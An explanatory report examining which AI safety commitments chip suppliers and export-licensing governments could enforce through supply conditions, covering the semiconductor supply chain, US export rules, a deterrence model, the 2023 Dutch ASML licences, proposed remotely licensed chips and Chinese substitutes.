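# Which AI safety commitments can be enforced through conditions on chip supply

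## The chip supply chain and the conditions a supplier can attach

Developers train advanced AI models on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel. A handful of companies, most of them based in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea or Japan, make these chips, the memory they use and the machines needed to manufacture them. Since October 2022 the United States has used this concentration to restrict China's access to the most powerful AI chips by requiring government licences to export them. Whoever controls the supply could also use it to promote AI safety, by delivering chips only to buyers who accept limits on how they use them. For example, a buyer might have to let outside experts test its models for dangerous abilities, or promise not to train a model above an agreed size.

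The supplier is either a company that makes chips or chipmaking equipment, or a government that licenses their export. The buyer is the company or state that receives the chips and makes the safety commitment. A supply condition is a requirement the buyer must meet to receive chips, or to keep receiving chips, parts, software or service. The supplier can enforce it only if it can detect a violation and then take away something the buyer needs. Companies at different points in the supply chain differ widely in what they know about their customers and what they can take away.

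### The layers of the chain

ASML, in the Netherlands, makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto discs of silicon called wafers. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML is the only company that builds EUV machines. Dylan, who used to lead policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, writes in *Challenges to Chokepoints* that ASML makes about 70 a year. It stations engineers with its machines, he adds, because some of the upkeep, such as replacing the wiring around the nozzle of the light source, takes a skill that people learn only on the job. With so few machines and its own staff beside them, ASML would find it hard to lose track of where they are or whether they work, but it has little business reason to learn who will buy the chips they help make.

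The factory may well belong to Taiwan's TSMC, the largest foundry, or manufacturer of chips that other companies design. TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025. It knows how many wafers each designer orders, and it works from the designer's layout of the chip. But TSMC wrote in its annual report that its role "inherently limits its visibility" of who uses the final products and for what (Taipei Times, 2025). Some months earlier, it had emerged that AI chips from its factories had reached Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions, through intermediaries.

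The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, has tried to make up for this lack of information. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out extra checks for foundries and for the companies that package and test chips. If the designer lacks approved or authorised status, the foundry has to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips until it can show otherwise, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). This guards against a designer who misdescribes a chip, but it gives TSMC no information about where an honestly described chip goes.

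An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. SK Hynix, of South Korea, is a leading maker, and its rivals are Samsung and the American company Micron. SK Hynix knows how many stacks it ships to each designer or packaging plant, but it ordinarily has no reason to track the memory once it is built into a finished processor.

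Nvidia, based in California, designs the processors and sells them to customers including server makers and the largest cloud companies. It can count the chips it sells to each direct customer. After the sale, it can also learn something from repair requests and from software that monitors temperature, power draw and errors, if the customer runs it and shares the results. But it may never learn that a customer has resold chips through a broker.

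Server makers such as Supermicro assemble the processors into servers, often eight in each, and know the serial numbers, delivery addresses and repair history. The servers then go into data centres. Some data centre owners, such as Equinix, rent space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own machines. Lawyers writing for Mondaq warn that these hosts may no longer be safe in assuming, as they used to, that export controls don't concern them. They advise hosts to know which GPUs are in their buildings, who owns and uses them, and for what purpose.

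Cloud providers, the largest of which is Amazon Web Services, own chips and rent out remote access to them over a network. The customer never handles the hardware and may be on another continent. The provider knows the account, the payment method, how many chips the customer rents and for how many hours. It does not ordinarily read the customer's code or data, and the account may be in the name of a front company.

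| Layer and example | What the company sees in ordinary business | What it does not ordinarily see |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines: ASML | Each machine, its factory and its working condition | Who buys the finished chips; anything about AI models |
| Fabrication: TSMC | Wafers per designer; the layout of each chip | The final user and the final use |
| Memory: SK Hynix | Memory stacks per designer or packaging plant | Where the finished processors go |
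| Chip design: Nvidia | Chips per direct customer; repair requests; operating data that customers choose to share | Resales; the purpose of a computation |
| Servers: Supermicro | Serial numbers, delivery addresses, repairs | Who rents the server later, and for what |
| Data-centre hosting: Equinix | Tenants, equipment on site, power consumption | The computations inside the tenants' machines |
| Cloud: Amazon Web Services | Accounts, payments, number of chips and hours of use | The person behind a front company; the content and purpose of the work |

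The companies that are hardest to replace are often the furthest from the AI model. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, and Zeiss, a German company one step further up the supply chain, has a monopoly on the mirrors inside them. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes ASML's position as a bargaining chip for the Netherlands. But neither company could tell whether an AI developer had skipped a safety test. Their leverage is also imprecise. If ASML stopped supplying TSMC to punish one developer, it would harm TSMC and its hundreds of customers. TSMC would be able to make fewer chips later, but the developer's existing chips would keep running.

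A cloud provider is far better placed to notice what a developer does, but a developer who dislikes its terms can try another provider. Nvidia falls somewhere in between, with a strong market position but only a partial view of what developers do. A developer that owns its data centre deals with neither a host nor a cloud provider, so the two kinds of company closest to the model can't attach conditions.

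### Training, inference, FLOP and TPP

Training is the computation that produces a model or substantially changes it. The developer's software repeatedly feeds the model data and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task, and the same chips can do both training and inference.

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Developers and regulators measure the size of a training run by the total FLOP it takes, regardless of how many chips it uses or how many days it lasts.

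For the chips themselves, US export law uses a different measure, total processing performance (TPP). The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations, hence the 2 in the formula. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Many chips can reach a higher advertised speed by skipping zeros in the data, but the rule uses the speed for "dense" data, zeros included.

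Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second on dense data. That figure already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the chip's TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16). At 8 bits, the H100 performs twice as many operations a second on numbers half as long, so its TPP is the same. The 2023 rule put a chip in its most restricted category at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure for the H100, equating 12 million TPP with about 750 of the chips, or 16,000 each.

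Total processing performance (TPP) is a fixed property of a chip, whoever owns it, and a laboratory can check it before the chip leaves the country. The size of a training run, however, depends on how the buyer uses the chips. For example, 10,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, would perform about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations if they ran at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days. The buyer could use those operations for one large training run, a hundred smaller ones, or inference for paying customers. A supplier who knew how many chips the buyer had and how many hours they ran could not tell from those figures which it was.

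### How an export licence works

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. In the United States, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which considers the parties to the deal and the risk that the chips will end up in China or with a military. For some destinations, the Bureau starts from a presumption of denial, so applicants should expect a refusal. It decides other applications case by case.

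*Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes four kinds of control that determine whether the exporter needs a licence. List-based controls apply to the item, so a chip above a certain TPP needs a licence for certain countries. End-user controls apply to named recipients, especially those on the Bureau's Entity List, such as Huawei. End-use controls apply to a purpose, such as building weapons of mass destruction or, since October 2022, making advanced chips in China. Services controls apply to the work of American people and companies, who may need a licence just to help a Chinese factory make such chips.

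Under the US foreign direct product rule, a chip from a foreign factory can fall under US control if its makers used American technology or software, or equipment derived from them. Exporters can be liable for breaking most US export rules even if they didn't mean to. According to lawyers writing on Mondaq, the civil penalty is up to about $370,000 or twice the value of the violation, whichever is greater. In the worst cases, prosecutors can seek up to 20 years in prison, and the Bureau of Industry and Security can bar the offender from receiving US goods.

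Other governments along the chain have weaker tools. CSIS finds that US allies have no real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule and that, except possibly in the European Union, their end-use controls cover only military uses and weapons of mass destruction. This limit matters for AI safety because a buyer's commitments on how it will train or test its models concern end use. The allies can add items to their national control lists, as the Netherlands and Japan did with chipmaking equipment in 2023, and could perhaps attach conditions to the licences for those items. It is unclear how far laws written for weapons could apply to the testing of AI models.

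### Conditions met once and conditions that continue

A buyer or exporter can meet some conditions once, before delivery, while others govern the buyer's conduct for as long as it has the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) includes both kinds. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, if the exporter meets a list of requirements. This opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, and comparable chips.

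Several of those requirements must be met before the chips leave the United States. An independent American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must test a sample from each shipment and certify the chips' performance. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay orders from American customers. It must also show that the total computing power of that product sent to China and Macau is no more than half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The Bureau can get the evidence for all of this from a laboratory or the exporter's sales records, and if a test fails, the chips stay in the United States.

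Other requirements concern what happens in China after export. The chips must not serve a military end use, and the customer must keep barred parties from using them remotely. A customer that rents out computing power needs the Bureau's agreement before it passes model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence application. The exporter certifies these points once, when it applies, but the certification covers years of conduct at sites the exporter does not run. Much of what the exporter knows about that conduct comes from the customer. The Bureau undertakes to confirm relevant parts of the certifications routinely, by methods it chooses.

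The limit of one half shows how a supplier can turn a continuing condition into a series of one-time checks. The exporter must recalculate the ratio for each licence application, counting everything shipped since the product went on sale, and an application that exceeds the limit goes back to the presumption of denial. These checks work only while the buyer wants another delivery. To control the use of chips already delivered, a government needs continuing authority over them, which the United States now claims. Morrison Foerster explain that, under a rule of November 2026, a change of use after delivery can require a new licence.

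### Governments that license and companies that sell

In an H200 sale, Nvidia and the US government are both suppliers, but they have different powers. The government can bind every exporter under its law. If Nvidia alone required customers to test their models for dangerous abilities, some would turn to AMD, its American rival. A licence condition would cover both companies, as the H200 rule already does. The government can also fine and prosecute, which no company can. But its information is limited, because it relies largely on what applicants write down. Even a government with close ties to its national champion can miss a good deal. Dylan reports that the Dutch government was surprised by how much ASML sold to China in 2023, even though it had issued export licences to the company that year.

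The company has the customer records, the engineers and the software. It can write conditions into a sales contract, and if the customer breaks them it can refuse repairs and updates or go to court. But it loses money when a condition drives buyers away, and it has little reason to look hard for breaches that would oblige it to stop selling. Licensing rules require the company to gather information for the government. Under the H200 rule, the exporter must obtain a description of how its customer screens its own users and give it to the Bureau, but the customer writes that description.

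### The commitments

A buyer could make six kinds of commitment in return for chips. They range roughly from commitments about hardware and customers, which suppliers deal with every day, to commitments about models and armed forces, which are outside their daily work.

- Customer and end use. The buyer is who it claims to be, and neither the buyer nor anyone it admits uses the chips for a forbidden purpose. Export licences already ask for this.
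- Location. The chips stay in the country, or the building, that the buyer declared.
- Computing power held. The buyer's total stock of chips stays below a cap, which the parties could state in TPP. Each supplier can add up its own deliveries, but not those of its rivals or of the second-hand market.
- Size of training runs. The buyer does not train a model with more than an agreed number of FLOP, or does so only after giving notice or getting permission.
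- Evaluations and safety practices. The buyer tests its models for dangerous abilities, protects the weights from theft, and holds back a model that fails.
- Arms-control undertakings. A state promises to keep AI out of certain military uses, such as the command of nuclear weapons, or to observe a treaty that limits AI development.

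## What makes a supply condition enforceable

A supplier can enforce any of the six commitments only if all five of these requirements are met. The agreement must define a breach precisely. The supplier must be able to observe a breach and attribute it to the buyer. The supplier must also hold something the buyer still needs, and the buyer must believe the supplier would withdraw it.

### Five requirements

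In January 2023 the United States persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* reports that some officials preferred to call the result an "understanding" because they had yet to work out some of the details. That autumn the Dutch licensed more shipments to China. US officials objected, and one later told Dylan that the commitment had been "garbled or misunderstood or not totally embraced". Because the governments did not publish the terms, outsiders still can't tell whether the Dutch violated them.

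The Dutch export rule of June 2023 is much harder to misread than the January understanding. It covers lithography machines that use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres or more and can align each layer of a circuit with the last to within 1.5 nanometres. An exporter can look up both numbers. A cap on the number of chips can be just as exact, but a promise to "develop AI responsibly" is as vague as the January understanding.

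A precise condition still fails if the supplier can't observe the breach. Suppose a buyer promises not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, then trains one anyway on chips it bought legally. Its orders, electricity bills and repair requests may look much the same as when it used the chips to run models for customers, so the supplier would see no reason to stop selling to it, even though it could.

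A manufacturer may be unable to tell who broke a supply condition, even when the breach is obvious. For example, customs officers might find 500 AI servers in a country where nobody has a licence for them. The manufacturer traces the serial numbers to a distributor, which says it sold the servers to two brokers, one of which has since closed. If the manufacturer cuts off the distributor, it may punish a company that the brokers deceived, but if it keeps supplying everyone, the smuggler goes unpunished.

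A state that has bought 50,000 chips in a single order, trained its own engineers and stockpiled spares may be hard to punish even if its violations are easy to detect. It loses little when the seller stops doing business with it, unless it wants more chips or newer ones.

Finally, the buyer must believe that the supplier will carry out its threat. In late 2026, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install its software for checking where the chips are. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce this rule or what the penalty will be, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. A neocloud that does not want to comply therefore has to guess whether Nvidia would give up sales to enforce the rule.

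### The deterrence inequality

A buyer that is thinking of breaking a condition can weigh what it would gain against what it might lose. The supplier deters it if

p × L > G

where p is the chance that the supplier detects the breach and punishes it, L is the value to the buyer of what it would lose, and G is the buyer's gain from the breach. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the gain is $2 billion and the loss is $10 billion. Then p must exceed 20 per cent. If the supplier acts on only half of the breaches it detects, it must detect more than 40 per cent of them.

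Poor attribution lowers p further. A supplier that observes 60 per cent of breaches, traces 70 per cent of those to the right buyer, and acts on half of the traced cases will punish 21 per cent of all breaches (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5), which is barely enough in this example. If it acted on three-quarters of the traced cases, it would punish 31.5 per cent without any new inspectors or software.

A bigger loss can make up for poor detection, but if L is smaller than G, even certain punishment won't deter the buyer. A government that thought a secret training run would win it a war might put G above anything a chip supplier could take away. Deterrence also depends on the buyer's own estimates of these figures, so a supplier's skill at detecting breaches won't deter a buyer who doesn't know about it.

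The inequality applies only if a buyer that keeps its promise also keeps its supply. If an honest buyer has a 10 per cent chance of losing its supply anyway, because of a false accusation or a change of policy, cheating adds only p − 0.1 to its risk. The supplier must then satisfy (p − 0.1) × L > G, so p has to exceed 30 per cent.

Chinese buyers have reason to put that chance much higher than 10 per cent. In 2025 Washington barred sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, but by the end of the year it had announced that it would allow sales of the more powerful H200. In December 2026 Congress was close to passing the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales to China of Blackwell chips, one generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. These decisions had more to do with US policy towards China than with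 the conduct of any one customer. A Chinese company that expects to be cut off whatever it does has little reason to keep a safety commitment in order to protect its supply.

### What a supplier can revoke

Revocation means withdrawing something the buyer still needs. A supplier can revoke several things, which differ most in how revoking them affects chips already installed and running.

| What the supplier withdraws | Speed | Effect on installed chips | Does it exist today? |
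|---|---|---|---|
| Future deliveries | Immediate for anything not yet shipped | None | Yes |
| Export licence | Immediate once the government decides, which may take months | The chips still work, though some uses may become illegal | Yes |
| Maintenance and spare parts | Months to years | The stock shrinks slowly as chips fail | Yes |
| Software updates | Months to years | The chips run on old software | Yes |
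| Working of the equipment, by remote signal | Almost immediate, if the signal arrives | They stop | Reported for ASML's EUV machines but unconfirmed; Nvidia denies that its chips allow it |
| Working of the chip, by refusing to renew a licence it needs to run | Days or weeks, when the current licence runs out | They stop or slow down | As published designs |

Stopping deliveries is the simplest way to enforce a condition, but the buyer keeps the chips it already has. Suppose a buyer has 100,000 chips, receives another 10,000 a month, and starts breaking a condition at the beginning of January. If the supplier catches the violation at the end of June and stops deliveries the same day, the buyer still has 160,000 chips. If the violation was a three-month training run, it ended in March. In those three months, the original 100,000 chips alone would have performed about 3 × 10²⁶ operations if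 they were H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

The buyer feels the loss later. A year after the stop, it still has 160,000 chips instead of the 280,000 it expected, and it has missed a year of newer chips. A company that is growing fast and planning its next data centre may fear that loss greatly. But it already benefited from the breach in March, and the supplier can't take back a finished model. A halt in deliveries is more useful against an ongoing breach, such as renting chips to a barred customer, because the buyer can end the breach to get its deliveries back.

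A government that revokes an export licence also stops deliveries, and it can stop them from every exporter under its law. It may claim some authority over installed chips too, as the United States does under its rule of November 2026. A foreign buyer that changes how it uses installed chips without the required new licence breaks US law, but the chips keep working, so the punishment has to come from fines, prosecution or the loss of something else.

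Withdrawing maintenance does most harm to the factories that make chips. If ASML stopped maintaining its machines in China, the factories' yields, the share of usable chips on each wafer, would decline within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). More than 300 installed machines would lose service, spare parts and software updates. Buyers can partly prepare by stockpiling machines. Chinese memory makers already have enough for three years of expansion, IO+ reports, though those machines will also need maintenance once they are running.

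Finished AI chips need much less attention. If 5 per cent of them failed each year (another invented figure), the buyer with 160,000 chips and no replacements would still have 152,000 after a year. Withholding software also takes effect slowly. The buyer can keep using the versions it has, but it gradually misses security fixes and support for new kinds of model.

The Match Act, a US bill, would press allies to restrict both the sale and the maintenance of advanced chipmaking equipment in China. Earlier versions would have banned ASML and other companies from servicing restricted machines there. In The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, Eastland reports that by December 2026 lawmakers had changed the ban to a requirement for US permission and were attaching the bill to the annual defence legislation. Eastland calls the change a small win for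 the equipment makers. It would also help anyone who wanted to use maintenance to enforce a commitment, because a factory has a reason to keep its commitments if its maintenance depends on a permit, whereas a permanent ban would leave it no maintenance to lose.

### The Dutch licences of 2023

A supplier may have all these powers and still be unwilling to use them. The negotiations between the United States and the Netherlands from 2022 to 2024 are a useful test because ASML is extremely hard to replace and Dylan has interviewed senior former officials from both governments.

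The dispute was over ASML's immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and can make chips two or three generations behind the best. The Netherlands introduced its licence requirement for the most advanced of them in June 2023. In September it issued licences that let ASML keep shipping them to China until January. Dylan cites reports that 21 DUV machines went to China in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023.

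US officials complained when they found out, and the Dutch government revoked part of the licence. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), dated 1 January, said that the revocation affected two models and a small number of Chinese customers, and that the company expected no material effect on its 2023 results. Dutch News' *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024) reported that a formal ban on exporting the same two models to China took effect the same day. The government therefore acted only after most of the machines had gone and when it was about to stop the trade anyway.

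The Dutch had good commercial reasons to be slow. ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the European Union, and 70 per cent of its sales of immersion machines that year came from China. One former US official told Dylan that the Dutch imposed the controls "because the United States was forcing them to". The reported reason for the revocation was also pressure from Washington, not a breach by the Chinese customers. The revocation would have taught those customers that their supply depended more on relations between two other governments than on their own behaviour.

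Dylan mainly asks whether the Netherlands could have used ASML to influence the United States, and doubts that the timing of the two countries' export controls shows that it did. Washington put controls on American equipment makers in October 2022, before its allies had acted, and Alan Estevez, the official in charge of export controls, called this a "down payment". The Dutch took months to follow and kept shipping in the meantime. Dylan argues that the United States would not have imposed its own controls unless it expected them to set back Chinese chipmaking, and that the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance.

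Throughout the talks, the United States could have used its foreign direct product rule to control ASML's exports itself. One former official described the rule as a "pistol on the table". The former US officials mostly said they had not used it sooner because President Biden wanted to rebuild alliances, though some concern that foreign companies would stop using American parts also played a role. None mentioned fear that the Dutch would retaliate.

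ASML's dependence on the United States helps explain this. The light source for its EUV machines comes from San Diego, its largest research site outside Europe is in Connecticut, and it makes the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. If the Dutch government had halted deliveries of EUV machines, it would have hurt American companies, but also ASML's own business. *Beyond ASML* (Yadav and Advani, 2026) even says that Washington has a "regulatory veto" over Dutch exports.

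Former officials may remember themselves as less worried than they were, and this is a single case. But the Dutch government's later conduct fits their account. In October 2023 the United States claimed control over exports of some older ASML machines. The Dutch did not retaliate, and in September 2024 they adopted a matching rule. ASML then had to apply to The Hague instead of Washington for licences to export these machines (ASML, *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement*, 2024).

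Dylan concludes that a middle power needs to meet three conditions before it has leverage over a leading one:

1. It controls something that the leading power can't easily replace.
2. Losing access would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
3. The middle power can withstand retaliation, at least for as long as the dispute lasts.

ASML's monopoly satisfies the first of these, but the Netherlands fails the other two. If the Netherlands threatened to withhold EUV machines until American AI companies let outsiders test their models, Washington would have good reason to doubt the threat. The United States is in a much stronger position against a cloud company in a small country, which can neither easily replace its Nvidia chips nor retaliate. Its position against China is less secure. Critics of the MATCH Act warn that Chinese companies would copy the equipment and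 that Beijing would retaliate, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

The Dutch government still objects to American control of ASML. In November 2026 it told Politico that the Match Act's reach over the company's sales to China was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The bill allows time to negotiate with allies, after which the US administration would have to impose the controls on foreign companies itself. A Chinese factory could therefore lose its maintenance even if the Dutch government preferred to continue it.

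### Equipment that can be switched off

When the Dutch revoked ASML's licence, the machines already in China kept working. A supplier that could disable its equipment remotely would not have this problem. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could remotely disable its EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. TSMC had given similar assurances, according to NL Times' *ASML can remotely disable chip machines if China invades Taiwan* (2024). The shutdown would reportedly work through the software updates that the machines need during maintenance. ASML declined to comment when The Next Web (2024) asked, and the claim remains unconfirmed. A remote shutdown may add little, because EUV machines need many technicians and would stop working without them, according to Evertiq's *ASML*. Neither a shutdown nor the loss of technicians would stop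 finished chips from running.

The owner of AI chips can block an "off" signal by disconnecting the chips from the internet and shielding them from radio signals. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes chips that stop unless they have recently received permission to run. Petrie's earlier design, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), would do this through firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip.

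A regulator would issue each chip with a licence, a small file that names the chip, gives a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. The regulator signs the file cryptographically. The chip checks that the signature is valid, that the licence names it, and that the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has used before. It then records the number and starts work, counting down the cycles. When the count reaches zero, it stops and looks for another licence. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under a week.

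*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) includes a version of chip licensing in which the chip keeps running at reduced capacity after its licence expires, rather than stopping completely. This milder penalty could be more credible, because a supplier might be more willing to slow down a hospital's computers than to shut them off.

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware version could be ready within a year and a more secure hardware version in two to four. He inferred from Nvidia's published documents that the H100 probably already had the necessary security features, but he could not tell how much tamper-resistant memory was free to record used licences. It might be only tens or hundreds of bits. If a chip has room for 100 licences and a working life of five years, each licence has to last at least 18 days, and the supplier may have to wait that long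 for the chip to stop. Owners could also save up licences for later use. To prevent this, the regulator could issue new licences only after receiving a signed statement from the chip that it had used its old ones.

Chips already sold could take part only if their owners installed the new firmware. Where governments can't compel them to, Petrie suggests making installation a condition of favourable treatment for future purchases, or of keeping the warranty. Using future deliveries to gain control over installed chips would work on the buyer that receives 10,000 chips a month, but not on one that wants no more.

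An owner could also try to tamper with its chips. Petrie's 2025 design spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each controlling an essential step such as addition or the routing of data. Each circuit generates a random number and accepts only a licence signed for that number, so the owner can't reuse an old licence. To run the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the logic around them. Petrie calculates that 10,000 security circuits would take up about half a per cent of an H100's area. His main concern is a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion, and he treats a state that openly attacks its own chips as a harder case. The design is for new chips, so it would not apply to those already installed.

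Even perfect licences would not make up for slow detection. In the example of the buyer caught in June, refusing to renew the licences could stop all 160,000 chips within weeks. The buyer would lose far more than it would from a halt in deliveries, but its three-month training run would already have ended in March.

### Objections to remote disabling

Nvidia opposes any such mechanism. It argues in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a hacker who gained control of a built-in switch could shut down equipment all over the world. Nvidia's processors are in CT scanners and air-traffic radar as well as data centres. The company cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that let the government hold a key to private messages. Researchers found flaws that could have let others tamper with it, and its existence undermined users' trust.

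Petrie's licences would avoid some of this. The scheme would not need to give the regulator, or a hacker, any way to read the owner's data or operate the chips, and it could cover data-centre chips but not scanners. The two remaining dangers concern the keys that sign the licences. A thief who copied the keys could issue unlimited licences and defeat the whole system, while an attacker who destroyed them could stop every chip. Petrie recommends splitting the power to sign among several organisations, using different keys for different batches of chips, and keeping backups in several places. Licences that last for days would give engineers time to repair a broken connection.

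These precautions reduce Nvidia's worry but don't remove it, and some of them conflict with each other. If a licence needs signatures from two out of three organisations, a thief must steal two keys, but any two organisations can stop every chip by refusing to sign. Longer licences protect honest users from an outage, but they also let a cheat carry on for longer.

Nvidia also complains that such switches could work without the user's knowledge and consent. A supply condition could avoid that, since the buyer would know about the mechanism and agree to it in the contract, and could have experts examine the design. The buyer's consent would be less free if it had no other supplier. Nvidia also regards even a disclosed switch as a permanent flaw beyond the user's control if it is wired into the chip.

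The Chinese government has already treated the possibility as a threat. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the "backdoor safety risks" of the H20, according to Fortune (2025). China Daily (2025) reported that the regulator claimed American AI experts had revealed that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor, and neither article gives technical evidence for the regulator's claim. But the episode suggests how Beijing would react to a chip that needed American permission to run.

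One way to reassure China would be to give it a share of control over chip licences. Petrie mentions that the countries in an international agreement could authorise chips together. If China and a neutral country could issue licences without the United States, Chinese buyers would be safe from a sudden American shutdown, but the United States could no longer punish a breach by itself. If every licence needed American approval, the United States would keep that power, but China's objection would remain. A shared scheme would therefore suit limits that both sides wanted better than limits that the United States imposed.

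### Chinese substitutes

The remaining objection is that buyers will turn to suppliers who attach no conditions, as many in China already have. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips there in the first half of 2026, down 44 per cent from a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. That gave Nvidia 34 per cent of the market and Huawei 28 per cent. The figures come from the research firm IDC, as reported in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. IDC did not specify which Nvidia models it counted or whether it included smuggled chips.

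Counting chips also overstates how far China has caught up, because Huawei's are weaker. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese companies together have more than half of the home market, but Nvidia still dominates the training of the most advanced models. Eric Xu, who heads Huawei, admits that Chinese chips are less powerful but points out that their supply is guaranteed. He says that Huawei outsells Nvidia in China, according to the company's own data (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*). Software also used to tie developers to Nvidia, but Huawei's chip-design arm says this has changed in the past 18 months. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has worked with Huawei's chips for more than a year and recently released tools to help others use them.

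Substitutes reduce L. If Chinese chips could offset 60 per cent of the hypothetical $10 billion loss, L would fall to $4 billion and p would have to exceed 50 per cent. If they could offset 80 per cent, L would equal G, and even a buyer certain to be caught would lose nothing overall by cheating. Beijing has reduced L further by requiring companies to get approval before they import Nvidia's chips, because the United States can't punish a company by withholding chips it doesn't receive. Eastland reports that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and told investors to expect no revenue from China.

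Some leverage remains further up the supply chain. Huawei makes its Ascend AI chips with the kind of ASML equipment that the Match Act would restrict, according to IO+, so ending maintenance of that equipment would eventually affect the substitutes too. China is also trying to replace the equipment. Yadav and Advani cite a Reuters report that China had built a prototype EUV machine by December 2025, but that it was not ready for commercial use.

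Buyers in other countries have fewer alternatives. Xu says Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand even in China, supplies only a limited number of customers abroad, and has no plans for now to expand there. A cloud company in the Gulf or Southeast Asia that lost its Nvidia chips for breaking a US licence condition could not switch to AMD, because the same condition would bind AMD too.

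## Checks on customers and end uses

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia orders 5,000 AI chips from an American server maker. Before shipping them, the server maker can look up the cloud company's registration, directors and owners. It is harder to learn who will rent the chips, because the cloud company may not have signed those customers yet, or may not want to name them to a supplier. It is harder still to find out what the customers will do with the chips, since even the cloud company doesn't ordinarily read their code or data.

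A buyer can be honest about who it is and still break a condition on who its customers are or how they use the chips. For example, a cloud company may be what it claims to be but rent half its chips to a front for a barred company. Or all its customers may be genuine, but one of them may be using the chips to design a weapon.

The further a chip's user is from the original sale, the more people the supplier depends on to tell it the truth. Suppose three companies stand between the supplier and a barred user, and each spots and reports such users 80 per cent of the time. The supplier will hear about only half of them (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said it happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer",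 according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Huang had an interest in placing the problem far from Nvidia, but server makers, distributors and cloud companies do stand between Nvidia and many of the people who use its chips.

### What a supplier can ask for

The simplest check compares the buyer's name with a government list of barred companies. A barred company can evade it by setting up a subsidiary under a new name, so suppliers also trace the buyer's shareholders up to its ultimate parent. In September 2025 the US government extended its restrictions to affiliates of companies on the list, but it suspended the change from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025). During the suspension, a subsidiary of a company on the list did not automatically fall under the same restrictions.

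A supplier can ask the buyer to sign an end-use statement, a written promise about what it will do with the goods. American rules on nuclear exports, reproduced by CustomsMobile, are a strict example. Before the exporter applies for a licence, the final user must certify that it will not use the items, or copies of them, in certain nuclear activities. It must also promise to get written permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security before it re-exports most items. A signed statement helps once someone has discovered a breach by other means, because the signer can hardly claim to have misunderstood the condition, but it doesn't show whether the buyer is lying.

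Records of past sales help a manufacturer trace smuggled servers, and they can also reveal that a company bought more chips than it appears to use. If the Malaysian cloud company bought 5,000 chips but its accounts show that it rents out only 1,000, it needs to explain what it did with the other 4,000.

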